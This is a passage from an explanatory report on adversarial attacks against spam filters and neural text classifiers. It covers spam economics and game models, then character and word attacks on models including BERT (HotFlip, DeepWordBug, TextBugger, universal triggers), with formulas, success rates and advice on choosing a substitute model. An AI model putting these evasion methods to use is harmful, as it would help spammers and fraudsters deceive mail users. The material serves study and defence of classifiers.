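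| Spammer's changes | Naive Bayes, cost 10 | Filter with reply, cost 10 | Naive Bayes, cost 1,000 | Filter with reply, cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | | 165 | |
| 20 added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| 200 added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| 20 synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

The new filter, built to counter these attacks, fully recovered the performance lost when spammers added words. When they substituted synonyms, 70 more spam messages still got through than with no attack, with the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10. The new filter blocked at most one legitimate message in each test, while naive Bayes blocked one or two.

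These results assume that the spammer knows every weight in the filter but believes the operator is unaware of the attack. They also assume that the operator knows the spammer's costs and gains, has training mail that nobody has tampered with, and expects the spammer to make exactly the best move. If a message is easy to disguise, the new filter therefore assigns zero probability of spam to the undisguised version, since a rational spammer would never have sent it. A spammer who sent the original prize advertisement without disguising it would get it through, according to the formulas of Dalvi and colleagues.

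Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker starts without knowing the weights and has to learn enough about the filter to attack it. They gave efficient methods for learning this about filters that add up weights. Later game models had no fixed order of moves, and researchers used them to look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. An operator can then choose the words or other features that will still be useful once spammers have adapted, even if others work better at first. Dalvi and colleagues had shown that an equilibrium always exists in a simplified version of their game, but thought that computing one would usually take far too long.

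When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns, with the spammer estimating the filter's weights from its decisions in each round, play never settled. The spammer padded messages with the words the filter most strongly associated with legitimate mail, and after retraining, the filter no longer counted those words as innocent. The spammer then switched to other words. Because the first set no longer appeared in spam, it looked innocent again after the next retraining, and the spammer could reuse it.

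### What spam earns and what it costs

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer gained twenty times as much from a delivered message as he lost by adding a word. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured what spam brought in. They studied Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that its operators control remotely). Storm's computers fetched their templates and address lists through relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and replaced the links in passing spam with links to their own copy of the online pharmacy it advertised. The copy showed an error message at the checkout and took no payment. Kanich and colleagues counted each visitor who reached the checkout as a sale, though some might not have completed the purchase.

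| Stage, March to April 2008 | Number | Emails sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 4.2 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 33,000 |
| Sales | 28 | 12.4 million |

The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 for every million emails. Such pharmacies paid roughly half of each sale to whoever had brought in the customer, so a spammer would have earned about $3.93 per million. Hiring someone to send the spam reportedly cost just under $80 per million, so anyone who paid that price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators advertised the pharmacy themselves and so paid little beyond the cost of running the botnet. The eight relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, which suggests that the whole campaign brought in some $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500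 a day while it was active. A campaign that never paused would bring in about $3.5 million a year. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their figures to other campaigns, and 28 sales are a small basis for any estimate.

With margins this thin, a trick that gets twice as many messages past filters is valuable because it can double sales without sending more messages. The trick costs almost nothing, so W in the game is close to zero, since Storm's software already assembled a different version of the message for each address. Spammers can also make up for better filters by sending more, and Kanich and colleagues thought content filters had pushed them to do so.

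A spam campaign can also be profitable even if the best filters block almost all of its messages to their users. The researchers added test accounts to Storm's address lists, and Gmail let fewer than one pharmacy message in 14,000 into the inbox, while Hotmail let in none. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection. Recipients in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria followed the links most often, and those in the United States least often. Kanich and colleagues attributed this difference mainly to the quality of filtering and to what users knew about spam.

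The email is also only the first step in a sale. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected almost a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised shops. In one case, a botnet delivered a Viagra advertisement on 27 October linking to a nine-day-old web address. The address used a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The shop belonged to a sales programme based in Russia, the payment page ran on a computer in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. Ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

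Most parts of a spam business are easy to replace, but the bank is an exception. Levchenko and colleagues found that "just a handful of banks" handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in spam, so a shop that lost its bank had few others to turn to. Text filters put pressure on the wording instead, which is the easiest part to change because a spammer can generate new wording in seconds. The credit card networks could fine or exclude banks that served such shops, but Levchenko and colleagues saw no sign that the networks were doing enough to stop the trade.

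Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must be higher, because the estimate of harm covers only the United States. Hern (2012), in an article also called *The economics of spam*, quoted some of the costs that Rao and Reiley had listed: the time people spend wading through spam, mail servers with more than five times the capacity they would otherwise need, and important messages that end up in the junk folder. Spammers bear almost none of this harm, so it gives them no reason to stop.

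### Why operators do not simply make filters stricter

Lost legitimate messages are also what keeps operators from blocking everything that looks suspicious. The number of these false positives depends on how much of the mail is spam. If p is the share of spam in the mail, c the share of spam that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate mail that it blocks by mistake, then the share of blocked messages that really are spam is

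cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 5% of a million messages are spam and a filter blocks 98% of the spam, or 49,000 messages. If it also blocks 0.8% of the 950,000 legitimate messages, or 7,600, about 87% of the messages it blocks are spam. If it blocks 2% of the legitimate messages, or 19,000, that share falls to 72%.

| Share of spam in the mail | Legitimate mail blocked by mistake | Spam messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam among blocked messages |
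|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 49,000 | 7,600 | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 49,000 | 19,000 | 72% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 784,000 | 1,600 | 99.8% |
| 80% | 2% | 784,000 | 4,000 | 99.5% |

When 5% of mail is spam, only 1,000 spam messages get through. If the operator lowered the threshold until the filter caught all of them, and the rate of mistakes on legitimate mail rose from 0.8% to 2% as a result, the filter would stop 1,000 more spam messages and 11,400 more legitimate ones. The operator would be worse off even if blocking a legitimate message did no more harm than letting a spam message through.

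The lower half of the table looks far better, and estimates from the period put spam at up to 80% of all attempts to send email. But blocklists and other checks on the sender stop much of that spam before it reaches a text filter. In the Storm campaign, the recipients' mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages. As these early checks improve, legitimate mail makes up a larger share of what reaches the text filter, and a larger share of the messages it blocks are blocked by mistake.

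The losses that Dalvi and colleagues assigned to errors can be turned into thresholds. Let q be the probability that a message is spam, and let a correct decision be worth 1, a delivered spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. Blocking is the better choice if

q − 10(1 − q) > −q + (1 − q)

which holds when q is above 0.85. If a blocked legitimate message costs 100, the threshold rises to 0.98, and at 1,000 to 0.998.

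A high threshold makes the spammer's work easier. With the threshold at 0.85, the invented filter still blocks the prize advertisement, which has a probability of 0.88, but adding the single word "Monday" is now enough to get it through. At 0.98, the advertisement passes unaltered. The same effect appears in the linguistics mail, where naive Bayes missed 94 unaltered spam messages at a false-alarm cost of 10, 124 at 100 and 165 at 1,000. Some spam therefore gets through without any obfuscation, which the operator accepts in order to protect legitimate mail.

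### How quickly spam changes

People who worked on filters commonly believed that spammers constantly changed their techniques. *The game goes on* (2006), a talk at the security conference Virus Bulletin, called spam perhaps one of the most rapidly changing forms of communication. Pu and Webb tested this belief the same year by running SpamAssassin on several years of archived spam. Each SpamAssassin rule detects a particular feature, such as a misspelled "Viagra" or an impossible date, so the share of messages that match a rule over time shows how the use of a technique changed. Of 495 rules, 48% matched techniques that died out or nearly did, and 13% matched techniques that persisted although the filter could detect them. The other 39% fluctuated or showed mixed patterns.

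Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007. It found that 51% of techniques died out, 31% persisted and 18% had a more complex history. The two studies' agreement on extinction is weaker than it looks, because they used different criteria. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also count a technique as extinct if it was consistently absent from the mail. The studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, with many different rules.

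In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) used a much larger collection, with 2.2 million messages caught between 1998 and 2010 by spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. They ran all the messages through six versions of SpamAssassin released between 2002 and 2009, using only the rules that examine the messages themselves. The table shows how common some techniques were before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for them.

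| Technique | Share of spam before the rule | Share of spam after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of a Microsoft Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line entirely in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Message only in HTML, the layout code of web pages | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

The third row relates to a forecast by Graham-Cumming. Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* (2003) quoted him as expecting "an enormous drop in HTML spam" and more chatty plain text. HTML-only messages became about a third less common, a much smaller drop than he expected, though tricks that used HTML to disguise a message declined steadily.

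Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers notice when a filter detects a technique and then use it less. In most cases, the rules in a new version of SpamAssassin matched fewer messages after its release. The timing alone does not prove that the filter caused the decline, because developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time, and a technique at its peak is likely to decline whatever the filter does. The HTML disguises, for instance, began to decline at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin first had rules for them.

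There is stronger evidence that old and new techniques coexist. In 2010 the newest version matched the most rules for about 60% of the spam, but an older version matched more for the rest. About a fifth of current spam was of a kind that every version since 2002 had mostly recognised, probably because it named products such as Viagra without disguise. Guerra and colleagues suggested that some spammers used outdated software or still trusted old methods.

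A 2004 analysis by Sullivan combined the SpamAssassin results for 2,500 spam messages into two measures. One stayed constant over time and accounted for 70% of the variation between messages, while the other changed and accounted for 16%. Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. Wang, Irani and Pu nevertheless described spam as "continually changing" in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, which examined 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013. The two descriptions are compatible because individual techniques come and go, sometimes within a year or two, but thousands of senders do not all switch at once, so the overall mixture changes slowly. A campaign can also drop one trick and carry on with others, as one did in 2026.

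### What this means for retraining

Lowd and Meek had found that retraining restored their filters after a good word attack, and the decline of older rules in SpamAssassin confirms that filters need regular updates. But a filter trained only on last month's spam may stop detecting techniques that are still in use or that later return. Guerra and colleagues may have seen this happen. SpamAssassin's January 2007 version had been the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 and less than 30% of the spam from 2007, yet its share rose again in 2010. They suspected that spammers had gone back to an old technique because the newest version no longer detected it well, much as the good words in the repeated game became useful again after a pause. They proposed combining old and new filters, but each additional filter can add its own false positives, so the operator would still have to monitor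 them.

Small spam campaigns can escape attention. Guerra and colleagues observed that SpamAssassin's developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. One kind that fell below this level in 2001 got past most later versions of the filter and had become slightly more common again by 2010.

A filter can also become outdated while the wording of spam stays the same. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, showed that the amount of spam varies from day to day and week to week, and that its share of all mail shifts considerably over time. Naive Bayes accounts for this share by adding the constant ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] to the score, which is 1.39 if 80% of the mail is spam and −2.94 if 5% is. A filter trained on mail that is 80% spam and used on mail that is 5% spam therefore gives every message a score that is 4.33 too high. That is almost as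 much as the word "madam" added in Graham's filter, and enough to block many harmless messages until the operator corrects the constant.

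## Character attacks on neural classifiers, 2016 to 2019

Graham's filter treated "V1agra" as stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra" because it kept a separate weight for every word in its training mail. Neural networks instead compute a label from the embeddings of all the tokens in a message, and a misspelled word often gets an embedding that has little in common with the original word's.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attack on neural classifiers, from 2016. The attacker picked a word at random, shifted its embedding in the direction that increased the classifier's error, and replaced the word with the one nearest to the new point. The replacement could be completely unrelated to the original. Changing a letter is simpler, and readers usually still recognise the word. The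 paper cites a psychological study in which swapped letters slowed people's reading by only about 11%.

### How a typo changes the input

A word-level network has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with a single "unknown" token. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, as Gao and colleagues point out, while a vocabulary often has no more than 50,000 words, so a random typo rarely produces another known word. In the running example, "fr3e", "fre" and "frree" all become the unknown token, so the network cannot distinguish any of them from a misspelled "meeting".

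BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces. Its tokeniser takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the remainder. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, printed the tokeniser's output for sentences from film reviews before and after they added typing errors.

| Original word | Tokens | Misspelling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
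| nature | nature | natuee | nat + ue + e |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat + hee |
| driving | driving | drivibg | dr + ib + g |
| directions | directions | dirsctioje | dir + sc + ti + oge |

Splitting a word does no harm in itself. BERT also splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", whose embeddings together come close to the meaning of the word, but the combined embeddings of "nat", "ue" and "e" do not come close to the meaning of "nature".

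Kumar and colleagues replaced random characters in reviews with their neighbours on the keyboard and measured how well BERT classified the reviews as positive or negative. BERT's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.79 when 5% of the characters were wrong and to 0.62 at 10%. The scores fell even though BERT's training reviews contained the same proportion of wrong characters.

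An attacker can choose where to place a typo. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one typo in the most influential word of each film-review sentence reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in a random word reduced it to 86.1%, and one in the least influential word reduced it to 91.7%.

Word-counting classifiers seem to tolerate random typos better than neural ones. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a 2007 test in which errors in up to 40% of the words harmed naive Bayes and another classifier from that period less than expected. These classifiers add up a score for each word, so a typo removes one word's score and leaves the others unchanged. In a network like BERT, a typo can also affect how the surrounding words are processed.

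One possible remedy is to use networks that take single characters as input. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) explains that a typo changes such a network's input only slightly, while it can replace all the pieces of a word in a network like BERT. But the evidence that character networks are more robust is mixed, and they are much slower because their inputs are longer. The first of the well-known letter attacks targeted a character network.

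### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, adapted the white-box method for images to letters. The network represents each character of a text as a row of numbers with one place for every character in the alphabet. The place of the actual character holds a 1 and all the others hold 0. Replacing the letter a with the letter b therefore means changing one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If J is the network's error, the effect of this replacement at the j-th character of the i-th word is approximately

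ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

The two terms are the slopes of the error with respect to the places of b and a. Suppose the slope at the third character of "free" is 0.5 for "3" and −0.8 for "e". Writing "fr3e" should raise the error by about 0.5 − (−0.8) = 1.3. The attacker calculates this for every position and every possible replacement character, and picks the replacement with the largest estimated increase.

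The formula saves a lot of computation. The running example has 49 characters, so with an alphabet of 70 there are 49 × 69 = 3,381 ways to replace one of them, and testing each would take a separate run of the network. HotFlip needs only one forward run to compute the error and one backward run to compute all the slopes. The result is only an estimate, because a slope describes very small changes and a replacement is a full step from 0 to 1. The attacker therefore recalculates the slopes after each replacement. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the ten most promising versions at every step. They treated an inserted or deleted letter as a series of replacements, because all later letters in the word move by one place.

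Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that sorts news articles into four categories. The network assigned an article about a township marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism" to world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network assign it to science and technology with 95% confidence. By changing at most 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the network give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. When the wrong answer needed only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters on average. The median accuracy of people sorting the same articles fell only from 87.5% on the originals to 85.7% on the altered versions.

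Character networks compute an embedding for any string of letters, so they have no unknown words. Ebrahimi and colleagues think this makes them more fragile, since the embedding of a misspelling can be close to those of other words. The nearest words to "loral", a misspelling of "local", were "moral" and "coral", and the nearest to "taln", from "talk", were "tall" and "tale". Neither original word was among the five nearest.

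A spammer can rarely use HotFlip directly, because an email provider does not reveal its filter's slopes.

### DeepWordBug

Gao and colleagues designed their attack, DeepWordBug, for an attacker who sees only the scores. It misspells the most important words, and they tried four ways of ranking them, where F is the score for the label that the classifier originally gave:

- The replace-1 score is the drop in F when the unknown token takes the word's place.
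- The head score compares the text up to and including the word with the text that ends just before it.
- The tail score compares the text from the word onwards with the text that starts just after it: F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ).
- The combined score is the head score plus a multiple of the tail score.

The invented filter scores "free prize. Click the link to claim it." at 0.82 and the same text without "free" at 0.50, so the tail score of "free" is 0.32. The tail score of "prize" is 0.27. An attacker using this ranking would misspell "free" first and "prize" second.

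The program misspells a word by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Taem" for "Team"), substituting a random letter ("Texm"), deleting one ("Tem") or inserting one ("Tezam"). It makes a fixed number of edits without checking whether the label has already changed. The choice among the four methods made little difference against a word-level network, because nearly every misspelling becomes the unknown token. Enlarging the network's vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words hardly helped.

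The table shows the accuracy of two networks before the attack and after up to 30 letter substitutions. The word network is an LSTM, which processes words in order. The attacker ranks the words by tail score. The other network is convolutional and looks for short patterns of characters. The attacker uses the replace-1 score against it.

| Texts | Average length in words | Word network | Character network |
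|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 190 | 96.4% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 76.4% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 130 | 95.9% → 34.5% | 95.3% → 42.8% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 83 | 95.5% → 42.6% | 95.2% → 46.4% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 54 | 98.7% → 28.5% | 98.4% → 74.9% |
| News articles, 4 topics | 41 | 90.5% → 21.3% | 90.0% → 30.8% |

The limit of 30 edits allows a much larger share of a short text to be changed. In the attack on the word network, each edit misspells a different word, so 30 edits affect about 16% of the words in an average Enron email but almost three quarters of those in a news article. Few readers would overlook that many errors, and Gao and colleagues did not test how well people understood the altered texts.

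Misspelling random words hardly affected most of the networks for reviews and news, but it cut the word network's accuracy on Enron emails to 67.8%. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of all unknown tokens were in spam, which probably taught the network to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam. The attack is therefore better at getting legitimate mail blocked than at getting spam delivered, so the fall to 25.8% exaggerates what a spammer could gain.

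Some spam did get through, including an advertisement for cheap loans in which "refinance" already appeared as "ref inance". Its spam score fell from 1.00 to 0.14 after the program changed "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands". In 90% of the successful attacks on Enron emails, the network was more than 90% confident of the wrong answer, so an operator could not have caught such cases by holding back messages with uncertain scores.

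### Commercial services and translation

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to commercial services. Its program finds the sentences that contribute most to the score, then the most important words in them. For each word it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a similar-looking one or a keyboard neighbour, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the change that lowers the score most and stops as soon as the label changes. A separate program rejects the text if it estimates that the meaning has changed too much.

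The first four services in the table rated film reviews as positive or negative. Perspective, a Google service for moderating comments, rated comments as toxic or not.

| Service | Accuracy before the attack | DeepWordBug success rate | TextBugger success rate | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
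| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |

TextBugger did better with fewer changes mainly because it compares several misspellings of a word, while DeepWordBug uses whatever misspelling it generates. Li and colleagues also had 297 online workers label original and altered texts. Their labels were correct 95.5% of the time for the originals and 94.9% for the altered texts, and they noticed only 30% of the inserted errors. They spotted inserted spaces most easily and usually missed a "1" in place of an "l".

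None of these services was a spam filter, and the figures apply to their 2018 versions. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the errors in their next versions.

Neural machine translation has the same weakness. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added errors to German sentences and had three networks translate them into English. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation.

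| Network's input | No errors | Two letters swapped in each word of four or more letters | One keyboard typo in each word | Errors collected from human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, built up from their characters | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Characters | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Word pieces | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

An error in nearly every word is an extreme test. The human errors, which no attacker had chosen, are more realistic. They affected only about 40% of the words but cut every network's score by more than half. The network that used word pieces started out almost level with the best one but lost the most from every kind of error, as expected, since a typo breaks up its tokens. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on artificial typos recovered between 20% and 50% of the loss from human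 errors.

### Why an attack on one model may work on another

DeepWordBug and TextBugger need many scores from the model under attack, but outsiders cannot see a spam filter's scores. Attackers can instead develop altered texts on a substitute model, as long as those texts also fool the real filter, which researchers call transfer.

Gao and colleagues altered texts to fool one LSTM, then tested them on others. The accuracy of those other networks fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, even when they used different embeddings. Li and colleagues found less transfer to commercial services. Their altered film reviews succeeded 82% to 95% of the time against the classifiers they were made for, and 14.5% to 39.5% of the time against the services. For toxic comments, the highest rate against the services was 54%.

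The difference probably has to do with tokenisation. All of Gao's LSTMs worked with whole words, so a misspelling outside one model's vocabulary was usually outside the others' too. A service that splits words differently, or corrects spelling first, gives its classifier different input.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, used 63 models to examine the causes of transfer. As a baseline, they trained the same design twice from different random starting values and measured how many altered texts transferred from one copy to the other. They then varied one property at a time. On news articles, a different tokenisation moved the transfer rate 29 percentage points away from the baseline, a different network design 20, different embeddings 9 and a different number of layers 7. A second attack method gave the same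 order, but with differences of only 1 to 3 points. Both methods replaced words with synonyms, so the experiment does not directly show how misspellings transfer. Tokenisation should matter at least as much for misspellings, since it determines what the network receives in place of the misspelled word.

Attacks also transfer better from BERT-family models to LSTMs than the reverse. Of the altered texts made for the BERT family, 36% fooled LSTMs, while 19% of those made for LSTMs fooled BERT-family models. Yuan and colleagues observed that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect. A spammer who does not know which type the target uses would therefore do better to practise on a BERT model.

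### Newer tests on spam

Since 2025, several groups have tested letter edits on spam filters built with DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. Their results vary widely, mostly because they used very different edits.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, used an LSTM to find influential words in Enron emails and changed about 30% of the letters in each. Inserting letters, which turns "localhost" into something like "loscahblhost", reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 98.6% to 64.4%. The same choice of words reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 77.1%, so the attack again transferred only partially. DistilBERT also lost much of its accuracy. It is unclear how much this would help a spammer, because the results list nearly all the new errors as false positives, while Hotoğlu and colleagues explain them as spam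 that got through.

Random errors must be very frequent to do similar damage. In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), DistilBERT correctly classified 98.0% of uncorrupted emails, 94.3% with 5% of the characters corrupted, 84.2% with 10% and 54.5% with 20%. An email with one character in five wrong could hardly pass as a message from a bank. Training on corrupted text raised accuracy at the 20% level to 91.6%.

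A few mild edits may not be enough to evade a neural classifier. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT on text messages and applied a fixed series of changes to a handful of spam messages: substitutions such as "URG3NT", extra spaces, and "Thanks for your time." at the end. DistilBERT still caught every message it had detected before the edits. It also caught one it had originally missed, whose spam probability rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after the substitutions. The researchers tested few messages and did not search for the most damaging edits, so the results are weak evidence of how DistilBERT would perform against a determined attacker.

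The broadest of the new tests, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), went beyond DistilBERT to messaging apps, spam-checking services and freely available models. It used only alterations that survive delivery to a real phone, including visible misspellings and homoglyphs. Every system missed more than 5% of unaltered spam and was vulnerable to at least some of the altered messages. As a defence, Salman and colleagues applied the findings on transfer by combining classifiers with different tokenisers and blocking a message even if only a minority labelled it spam. This caught many more of the altered messages but also blocked more legitimate ones.

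## Replacing and deleting words, 2017 to 2023

A spelling checker that runs before the classifier can undo many character attacks, but not attacks that use only correctly spelled words. From 2017 on, researchers misled neural networks by adding, deleting and replacing whole words. They mostly tested these attacks on film reviews, news articles and reading exercises, so the success rates do not apply directly to spam filters. However, the experiments show which words a network relies on.

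### Added sentences

A good word attack adds words that count as evidence for the wrong label. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, found that added text also misleads programs that answer questions. These programs are given a question and a Wikipedia paragraph, and must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. Jia and Liang appended one sentence to the paragraph and changed nothing else.

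Their program builds this sentence from the question. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaces "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", so that the new sentence won't answer the original question. It then takes a made-up answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park", and combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid online workers correct the grammar and throw out sentences that contradict the right answer. The attacker tries the remaining versions, at most five, on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

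Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. The score measures how much the words of a system's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Adding one of the approved sentences at random, which required no access to the system, lowered the scores of the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely to between 39 and 47. Adding ten words of gibberish, chosen by a program that queried the system repeatedly, lowered the average for the same four to 6.7. People's scores fell only from 92.6 on the original paragraphs to 89.2 with a random sentence added.

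In 96.6% of the cases where a system gave a wrong answer, the answer came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. The systems reacted too weakly to a change in meaning, treating a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC because most of the other words matched. Most adversarial examples instead exploit a model that reacts too strongly to an unimportant change.

Training on such sentences seemed to help at first, raising one system's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different made-up answers, the score dropped to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain answers. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters may likewise have learned only the particular attacks they were trained on. The misleading sentences have since become much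 easier to produce. Jia and Liang needed about 50 handwritten grammar rules as well as the online workers, whereas in *Power in Numbers* (2024) the language model GPT-3.5 wrote five sentences for each of more than 70,000 questions.

### Triggers that work on any text

Jia and Liang's program has to generate a new sentence for every question. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looked for short sequences of words that produce the same error on almost any text. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. The search excluded words that express an opinion, such as "amazing", because they would have made the attack too easy.

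The search needs white-box access. It starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts and extends the method of HotFlip from letters to words. Let e be the embedding of a word in the trigger, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and L the network's error when the attacker's chosen label counts as correct. The program picks the replacement that minimises

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

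where ∇ₑL is the slope of the error with respect to e, averaged over the whole batch. The averaging makes the trigger universal, because a word that helps on only one text contributes little. The program repeats this for every position in the trigger and for further batches until the trigger stops improving. Longer triggers work better: one word left the network 46% accurate on positive reviews, and ten words left it 13% accurate.

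The clearest explanation of why triggers work comes from another task, in which a network decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues put the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, the accuracy of three networks fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less, although the search had used only two of them. In the training data, "nobody" was more closely associated with contradictions than any other word. Wallace and colleagues measured this association as

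log [P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label))]

which is zero if the word and the label occur together only as often as chance would predict. They then skipped the search and simply took words with high values. "No" reduced one network's accuracy on the same kind of pair to 2.3%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.5%. One could object that "no" and "nobody" really do alter what a sentence says, but "tv" does not. An attacker can find such words by counting them in similar data, much as Lowd and Meek found good words by comparing public collections of news and spam.

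A spammer could attach the same trigger to every message without querying the filter again, and could share it with others. But an operator who finds the same odd phrase in thousands of messages can block it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can detect ungrammatical sequences such as "zoning tapping fiennes". The triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) looked natural to people and still fooled classifiers. Natural triggers evade rules that look for odd wording, but a filter can still recognise a phrase that keeps recurring.

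### Deleting words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words to find out how few a network needs. Their program estimates how much each word matters to the network's answer, deletes the least important one, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. They expected the remaining words to explain the answer.

With the invented spam filter, the message loses its zero-weight words first, then "link", "won" and "claim", which leaves "free prize. Click" with a score of 0.62. Deleting another word would change the label. As one would hope, the three remaining words are a fair summary of why the message is spam.

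The words left after shortening often did not explain the network's answer. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the network's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about a paragraph shrank to an average of 2.3 words. In the task with two sentences, where the program shortened only the second, an average of 1.5 words remained. People scored 31.7 out of 100 on the shortened questions and 80.6 on the full ones. When choosing between a shortened question and one with the same number of words deleted at random, they preferred the shortened one only 54% of the time.

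In one example, a paragraph names the training grounds of two football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program deleted "Broncos" first, as the least important word. Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the network still gave the right answer with about 90% confidence, so it can't have been using the team's name to choose between the two places.

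Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Networks are trained only on texts that make sense, so they never learn to be less certain about nonsense. When they trained the networks further to be unsure about shortened texts, the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Wallace and colleagues found a similar reliance on a few cues. When they cut questions down to the first word, "who?", "when?" or "where?", their triggers made a network give the attacker's answer every time.

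This kind of deletion removes a text's meaning without changing its label, so it is not an evasion attack. But if a label depends on one or two words, an attacker has to change only those, and replacing them keeps more of the message than deleting them.

### TextFooler step by step

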